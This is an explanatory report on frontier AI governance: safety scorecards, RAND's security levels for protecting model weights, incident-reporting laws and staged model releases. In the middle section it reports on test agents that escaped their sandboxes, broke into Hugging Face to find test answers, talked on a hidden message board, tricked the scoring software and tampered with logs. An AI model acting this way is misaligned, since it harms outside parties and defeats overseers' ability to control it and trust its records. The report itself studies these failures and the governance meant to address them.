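OpenAI scored 83% from Wang and colleagues, who gave a point for the minimum that could reasonably count as keeping a promise, and 33% from Stelling and colleagues, who compared companies with an ideal drawn from mature industries. The scores differ because the standards differ, and neither measures the true size of the implementation gap.

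The rankings are more consistent than the scores, with Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places each time. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies score higher on all three measurements if they publish a lot, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. The results differ most clearly for Google DeepMind, which is far ahead of Meta in the expert grades but one point behind it on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their assessment's narrower focus. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while broader assessments also count safety research and published test results.

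The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It does not try to grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its index therefore leaves out most of weight security, one of the practices experts support most strongly.

Public documents are also a poor basis for comparing countries. Chinese developers publish fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, partly because they are subject to binding rules, such as those on security assessments and the labelling of AI-generated content, so the institute gave its experts a summary of those rules. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published safety framework, but neither did the French developer Mistral.

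Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, published that August, xAI says only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's scores as a result, but the two documents do not show whether xAI had stopped using outside testers or had only dropped the commitment.

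## Protecting model weights from theft

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can no longer filter that copy's answers, shut it down or call it back.

Stealing a model is also much cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal.

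RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and treats at least one of these leaks as the permanent loss of a leading model. Its advice covers only models whose developers have reason to keep the weights private. If a company publishes a model, as some do to support open research, there is no point in guarding its own copies.

### How RAND built its scale

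By 2024 several developers had promised security in proportion to a model's dangers but had not said concretely what that would involve. RAND wanted to give companies and governments a shared security scale. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists, and reviewed published evidence.

They first sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills. The weakest are amateurs, and the strongest are the most capable states pursuing a top priority. Each class can do everything the weaker classes can.

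They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some involve software flaws or stolen passwords, while others involve entering a data centre, compromising a supplier or bribing an employee. They found evidence of real-world use for most of the 38 and accepted the rest on the judgment or testimony of experts.

With the experts' help, they scored each vector for each class of attacker from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). A score reflects the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. Repeated attempts raise that chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

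1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to steal a model's weights has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A low chance per attempt therefore gives little reassurance to a company that many groups want to steal from.

The researchers placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. A company that plans only for criminals could overlook eight of the 38 attack methods, which were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes.

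The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but they differed widely about physical break-ins, suppliers, human spies and what states can do. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a good reason not to rely on known cases alone, but it also prevents outsiders from checking some of the judgments behind the highest levels.

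### The five security levels

RAND defines one security level for each class of attacker:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Require a second proof of identity at login; update software; give staff only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; track every copy; hire outsiders to test security |
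| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Cut the number of people with access; require several people to approve sensitive actions; harden the interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Isolate the machines that store the weights; limit in hardware how fast data can leave; ban personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the storage network off completely; supervise everyone who enters; buy only from extremely reliable suppliers |

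The levels are cumulative because each attack vector can be a separate route to the weights. Strong protection elsewhere doesn't help if a forgotten copy sits on a poorly protected server, so SL2 already includes keeping all copies in a few monitored places.

Reaching SL3 is a bigger step than reaching SL2, because a developer must assume that the attacker may already be inside the organization. A hardened interface lets researchers question a model or run approved experiments on it without letting them copy the weights. It also hinders an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

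The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting that number sharply, for example to a few dozen. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because researchers could keep working with the model without direct access to its weights.

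At SL4, the size of the weights helps the defender. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so limiting how fast data can leave makes them slow to steal. A one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to copy out at one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. Some experts thought such limits incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Whether a limit is practical probably depends partly on how the model is used. A research system can work under a tight limit, but a service that answers millions of customers has to send out a lot of data.

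The scale also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 100 with two layers, 1 in 10,000 with four and 1 in 100 million with eight. Real layers are rarely this independent, because one corrupt administrator may be able to weaken several at once.

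### Where known practice ends

SL1 and SL2 consist of known practices. The experts largely agreed on what these levels should include, and many companies, inside and outside AI, already use much of it. The practices in SL3 are mostly known too, though the experts differed over whether the level should be slightly stricter or looser. Its main measures require money and time rather than new research.

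A company can adopt some SL4 measures today, such as isolating its storage and banning phones near the machines. Another SL4 measure, confidential computing, would be harder to buy in a mature form. It uses a chip that shields data from the rest of the computer even while processing it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that the technology was not ready for everyday use.

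SL5 goes beyond known practice because several of its measures still need development, although the researchers avoided any that would need novel research. They also define SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks in its class, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most attacks in its own. The experts disagreed about whether SL5 was the right target. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

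A developer can still begin the slow preparations for SL5, because choosing a building site or talking to a chipmaker does not require a scientific advance.

### Preparing for SL5

The most detailed plan for these preparations comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose members include security staff from AI companies and data-centre operators. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's aim as optionality, meaning that developers could switch to SL5 within months of deciding to, but would not have to run at that level straight away.

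Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They want developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, where a model is worth more as an internal researcher than as a product.

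The draft centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in smaller enclaves within it, each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclaves, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defence failed. Researchers can try new code more freely in the surrounding network. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

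The draft concentrates on the parts of SL5 that take longest:

- **Buildings.** Developers would need sites built to rules for American intelligence facilities, with shielding against electronic eavesdropping and interlocking doors at every entrance. Nobody could be alone inside.
- **Chips.** AI chips would have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chip.
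- **Staff.** Companies would vet and monitor employees according to five levels of sensitivity. At least one custodian from the top level would have to help approve any operation on the weights.
- **Suppliers.** Companies would assess their suppliers continuously and inspect components for tampering or counterfeits.

Developers cannot meet every requirement in the draft through money and planning alone. The draft requires them to screen incoming data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate their models, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect such content from a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Confidential computing has advanced since 2024, but they still find gaps in the chips on sale.

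The same defences would hinder a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out of the company. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific protections to later versions. Anthropic already relies on weight security for this purpose. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by models used internally.

Security chiefs or their deputies at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, so it is more likely to fit how these companies work. Contributing did not commit them to adopting the standard or agreeing with all of it. The draft is far from complete, because SL5 would include most of the controls in existing government standards for highly sensitive systems.

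In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the American government and industry build data centres that can do both, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The much smaller first step would be to build pilot sites that can run models but not train them. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to leave in an ordinary data centre.

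### Protecting the methods as well as the weights

A state that cannot steal a model may still steal the knowledge of how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to this knowledge, which it defines as the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a thief who stole methods two years ahead of their own would need about an eighth of the computing power for the same result. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, since companies publish some of their methods and the thief may have found others independently.

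Methods are harder to guard than weights because employees know them and may be able to convey an important idea in a sentence, whereas a model's weights take up terabytes on a few servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people and careless procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, because an employee can reveal a secret in a conference talk or a chat with friends.

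The main defence is compartmentalisation, where employees learn only what their own work requires. This adds little burden at the two lowest levels. The third level adds formal rules for classifying information, separate networks and an insider-threat programme, all of which frontier developers could probably start on today. The fourth and fifth may involve shielded offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. These measures would hinder a research company more than guarding a file would, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other.

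Guarding only the weights would therefore narrow the gap but not close it. A state that steals a method still needs the chips, data and time to train its own model. A criminal gang usually lacks these, so secure weights would prevent it from getting the model even if the method leaked.

### How secure developers are now

Outside estimates of the leading developers' security differ. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes it as broadly equivalent to SL3, while *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most of the developers between SL2 and SL3. The difference matters because SL2 offers no defence against disloyal employees.

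Outsiders have little to base such estimates on because companies disclose little about weight security, as their 17% average on that White House commitment showed. Withholding some of this information is sensible. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it redacts the public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

Known security lapses at leading AI companies also provide little evidence about how well they protect model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, and that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "a failure of operational security" after its models gained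 unauthorised access to real computers during tests. These incidents show that security at the companies can fail, but none was a reported theft of weights.

Nevo points out that in its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop a criminal syndicate or an insider. For AI that could take over most AI research, the company recommended about SL4 but did not commit to it.

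Nevo also says that OpenAI promised no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This is slightly overstated, because OpenAI did promise in its framework to publish summaries of its security audits. But OpenAI did not say which attackers its security should stop, so readers would have no standard for judging the summaries.

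Anthropic promised more when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of protections called ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these as making the company's models harder to misuse and their weights harder to steal. ASL-3 is a different standard from SL3, despite the similar name. At the time, ASL-3 covered most attackers but excluded state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic, as well as insiders who could request access to systems that process the weights. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 was less demanding in that respect. Excluding insiders also weakens the defence against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account has the same access as the employee.

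Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, most recently in July 2026, so criticism of the 2025 wording may no longer apply. The company now keeps its security goals in the separate roadmap, which is easier to change. It promises to avoid weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questions why these goals are not in the policy itself and argues that the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

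In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model, partly to improve security. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company had also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Limiting use leaves a thief fewer accounts to exploit, but readers cannot tell from either step which security level the company has reached.

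### Are developers on course to resist states?

The main concern is timing. Thiergart and colleagues aim to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, but they note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Even if everything goes to plan, developers may therefore have models that can do AI research before they can protect them. The SL5 Task Force thinks this is likely if nothing changes. A state that stole such a model could use it for its own AI research, and could then catch up with the developer or overtake it.

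Anthropic quotes JD Vance, the American vice president, warning in February 2025 that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. He did not specify that they had stolen model weights.

Today's models do not justify every burden of an isolated network, so a developer can reasonably say it does not need SL5 yet, provided it has started on the parts that take years. AI may shorten some of the work, such as finding flaws in software, but it will do less to speed up constructing a shielded building or vetting staff. It will also help attackers, and Nevo fears they will adopt new tools faster than defenders.

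Another reply, which Google DeepMind gave in its framework, is that one company's security achieves little if its rivals remain easy to steal from. This argument is strongest for SL5, because SL5 would slow a company's research while a determined state looked for a less secure rival. It is a weaker justification for stopping at SL2, since a thief who wants the best model cannot get one as good elsewhere, at least until a rival catches up.

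Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company that behaves responsibly can push its rivals to do the same, because recruits and customers notice. This may work for practices that people can see, but it is less likely to work for weight security, because job applicants cannot compare defences that companies keep secret.

Developers can also fairly say that they cannot do this alone. RAND agrees about SL5, and Nevo wants the government to lead the effort. But companies have known for some time that ordinary corporate security would not be enough. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argued that developers should protect frontier models far beyond the usual commercial standard.

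On the available evidence, developers are probably not on course for SL5, since even the people working to make it possible expect it to arrive late. It is much less certain whether they have fully reached SL3. A developer could reduce some of this uncertainty without helping a thief by disclosing how many people can access its weights, whether it has chosen a site for a secure data centre, and whether it has agreed on security features with a chipmaker.

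## Reporting AI incidents

A developer that finds a fault in its systems can fix it without disclosing it. But other developers may well have the same fault, because they train similar models and test them in similar ways.

### From a fault to a fix

A report makes people safer only at the end of a chain of six steps:

1. Someone detects that a system has caused harm or nearly did.
2. They classify the event by type and severity, so that others can compare it with earlier ones.
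3. They notify a person or body that can act on it.
4. Investigators work out why it happened.
5. They share the lesson with everyone who might have the same problem.
6. Those people change what they do.

If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has, about 26% of incidents (0.8⁶) lead to a change. Making one step perfect raises that share to 33%. A law that gets every company to notify the authorities therefore achieves little if nobody investigates the incidents or shares the lessons.

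Near misses, in which something goes wrong without serious harm, are the most useful events to report. They happen more often than disasters, and people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

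The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports, even if nobody was hurt. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts those who can fix it. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can demand evidence.

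AI has no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation incident reporting. In California, developers report to a state agency, and only the attorney general can sue them for penalties. The attorney general can also pass incident reports to other officials, so a company has to assume that the attorney general will see its report. California law protects some employees from retaliation, mainly those whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no such protection.

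Some of aviation's advantages would be hard to copy. NASA receives so many reports that removing a name hides the source, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, so a description of an unusual model could identify its maker. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, whereas an AI developer may discover one only by searching its records. Models also change every few months, so lessons about them may go out of date faster than lessons about an approach to an airport.

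### What the law requires

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

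| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| What developers must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
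| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported these New York penalties when the governor signed the original bill.

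The four kinds of incident in SB 53, as set out in AGORA's copy of the law, are narrower than the name suggests:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
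- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore not in itself reportable unless someone is hurt. The law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also covers thefts causing property damage or loss, but this does not extend the developer's duty to report.

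Californian reports can also be very short. A developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the law does not require the office to investigate the cause or alert other developers. Every frontier developer has to report, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined for failing to.

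Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn of problems before anyone is harmed. But these summaries are a poor substitute for accounts of what went wrong, and a company that does few assessments will have less to report.

New York's shorter deadline will bring reports in sooner but won't widen the range of incidents that must be reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, define critical safety incidents identically. New York could fill in some of the detail later, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance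 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The European rules cover more. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Stolen weights count as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. Companies must also send updates while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, which gives them a reason to find the cause. These reports cover near misses only as background to a serious incident. Under all of these laws, a developer can keep most near misses to itself. The main exception is the fourth kind of incident in the Californian and New York laws, because a model's deception of its developer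 can be reportable even if nobody is harmed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

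California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. KQED reported that Hugging Face told the public on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If OpenAI had fully investigated that activity, it might have tightened its test environment before July.

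OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at the company, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring software into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

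These details would change how another developer responded. The July accounts gave developers good reason to strengthen their sandboxes. The August findings also gave them reason to look for hidden communication between agents and to keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

The investigators knew less about OpenAI's own conduct because, Mission Local reports, they had agreed at the company's request not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could explain much of what the agents did, but not why OpenAI needed another company to tell it about the attack. Apart from the redactions they noted, the investigators said, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

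### Why the break-in went unreported under SB 53

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why even that was doubtful. Public accounts at the time did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, so it was arguably not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the attack had caused little financial damage and no injuries.

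The evidence of log tampering came out after Snow's statement. It makes it easier to argue that there was deception, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. This sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law, which is that a company may need a thorough investigation to tell whether an incident is reportable, even though one purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation.

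One proposal is for developers to report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a failure of safeguards. Developers could send a short notice first and add details after containing the problem. This would produce more reports, many of them about trivial events, and officials would need staff to sort through them. The extra work seems reasonable, since companies already have to examine such events to understand their own systems.

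The European Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better than anything in SB 53. But the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits.

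### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires showing that the attack was reportable under SB 53.

The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state wants court orders to stop these practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

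OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company said in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, because "losing control" has no agreed definition and could cover anything from a brief connection to a forbidden website to an attack on another company. Bonta's office says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them, so outsiders cannot tell which were serious.

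The lawsuit also shows how far AI companies are from having the kind of waiver that aviation gives pilots who report incidents. OpenAI published more than SB 53 required, and the state is now suing it over the same events. That waiver would not cover everything alleged here, because it excludes deliberate violations. But the case could reinforce companies' fear that their records of risks will be used against them in court, unless the law protects them at least for near misses that they report promptly and then fix.

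### What companies share and what reporters find

Companies can also warn each other directly. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This can be faster than going through a government, and a company may speak more openly to engineers who have the same problem. But members share this information privately, so the public cannot tell whether they include their most embarrassing failures, and developers outside the forum may not receive the warnings.

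When one company discloses an incident, it can prompt others to disclose their own. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. They may have searched their records after hearing the news, or already known and found it easier to speak after a rival had.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so there would be many to investigate.

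Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs one that uses AI to summarise and label press coverage. Its entry *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* covers outsiders' reported access to Anthropic's model. The software classed this as a "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. This category covers a much broader range of near misses than the American laws do, but the database can include only those that journalists hear about. The July attack would not have appeared in it before Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Such a database is useful for tracking harms that many people experience, such as fraud or fake images, but much less useful for tracking events inside a developer's test environment.

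### How many incidents developers have reported

California has not published the number of reports filed under SB 53. The law exempts individual reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must instead produce an anonymised annual summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

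That summary may be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that few incidents met the threshold, that companies failed to detect them, or that companies broke the law by not reporting them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. OpenAI's count of 80 losses of control can't replace an official count, because it covers only one company and most of the incidents probably fell below the legal threshold.

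### The alerts promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alerts essential. They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". The last category could include many of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

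The declaration is much vaguer about how this would work. It sets no deadline for an alert and names no body to receive one. The signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA argues the declaration is too weak. On reporting, the criticism is fair, because a company could sign and then keep its next near miss to itself without clearly breaking any promise. Google, Meta, xAI, the United States and China are not on the list of signatories, so even a working alert system would leave out several of the developers most likely to need the warning.

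## Releasing models in stages

Developers use staged deployment to try to find a model's faults before many people have it, whereas incident reports help other developers only after something has gone wrong.

### Five stages and what the developer can undo

A model can pass through five stages of release, though developers often skip one, and many never publish the weights at all.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo | What it cannot easily undo |
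|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use | A small team of testers | Nearly everything: it can switch the model off, retrain it or delete it | Anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Wide internal use | Most staff, and the AI agents working for them | Staff access | Code the model wrote, and later models that staff built with its help |
| Selected outside users | Chosen organisations, through the developer's servers | Each organisation's access | Whatever those users have already learned or made |
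| General access through the developer's servers | Anyone with an account | Access for one user or for everyone; it can also add filters | Harm already done, and rival models trained on the answers |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Almost nothing, beyond taking down its own copy of the file | Every copy that people have downloaded |

The last step is the most drastic, and theft of the weights has a similar effect at any stage.

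A developer also has to notice a problem before it can undo a release. Undoing it becomes more disruptive as access widens from a few colleagues testing the model to many businesses whose products would break without it.

### What a stage is for

Each stage should produce evidence that could lead the developer not to start the next one. The developer decides in advance which findings would lead it to stop, and runs the stage long enough for any such findings to appear. It then chooses whether to widen access, fix the model first or withdraw it.

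Small early stages cannot rule out rare faults. If a model fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, when p is small:

p ≈ 3/n

If chosen users run a model 30,000 times without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 10,000 uses. A public service that handles 10 million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 serious failures daily. This is a good reason to expand access in several moderate steps instead of jumping from a few dozen companies to everyone.

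The calculation assumes that early users behave like later ones, and they usually don't. Engineers at a bank, for example, are unlikely to ask a model for help with a weapon. A developer can learn a lot about accidents from a trial with trusted partners, but much less about misuse. To learn about misuse, it needs people who attack the model, including testers from outside the company.

Some gradual launches are not staged in this sense. For example, a company that lacks the chips to serve everyone at once may open a model to paying subscribers first and to everyone else two weeks later, regardless of what the subscribers find. Outsiders can rarely tell which findings would have changed a company's plans, so the best evidence of staging is a step that the company delayed or cancelled because of what it learned.

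### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version with 124 million. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

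OpenAI released the smaller versions first. Anyone could download each version, so the company could not undo a release, but it could stop before publishing a more capable model.

By November OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of the version already public, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

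Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that academics could not check its claims without the model. The delay was also hard to enforce. OpenAI held back the full model for almost nine months. Six months into that period, in August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size replica, which took about $50,000 worth of computing.

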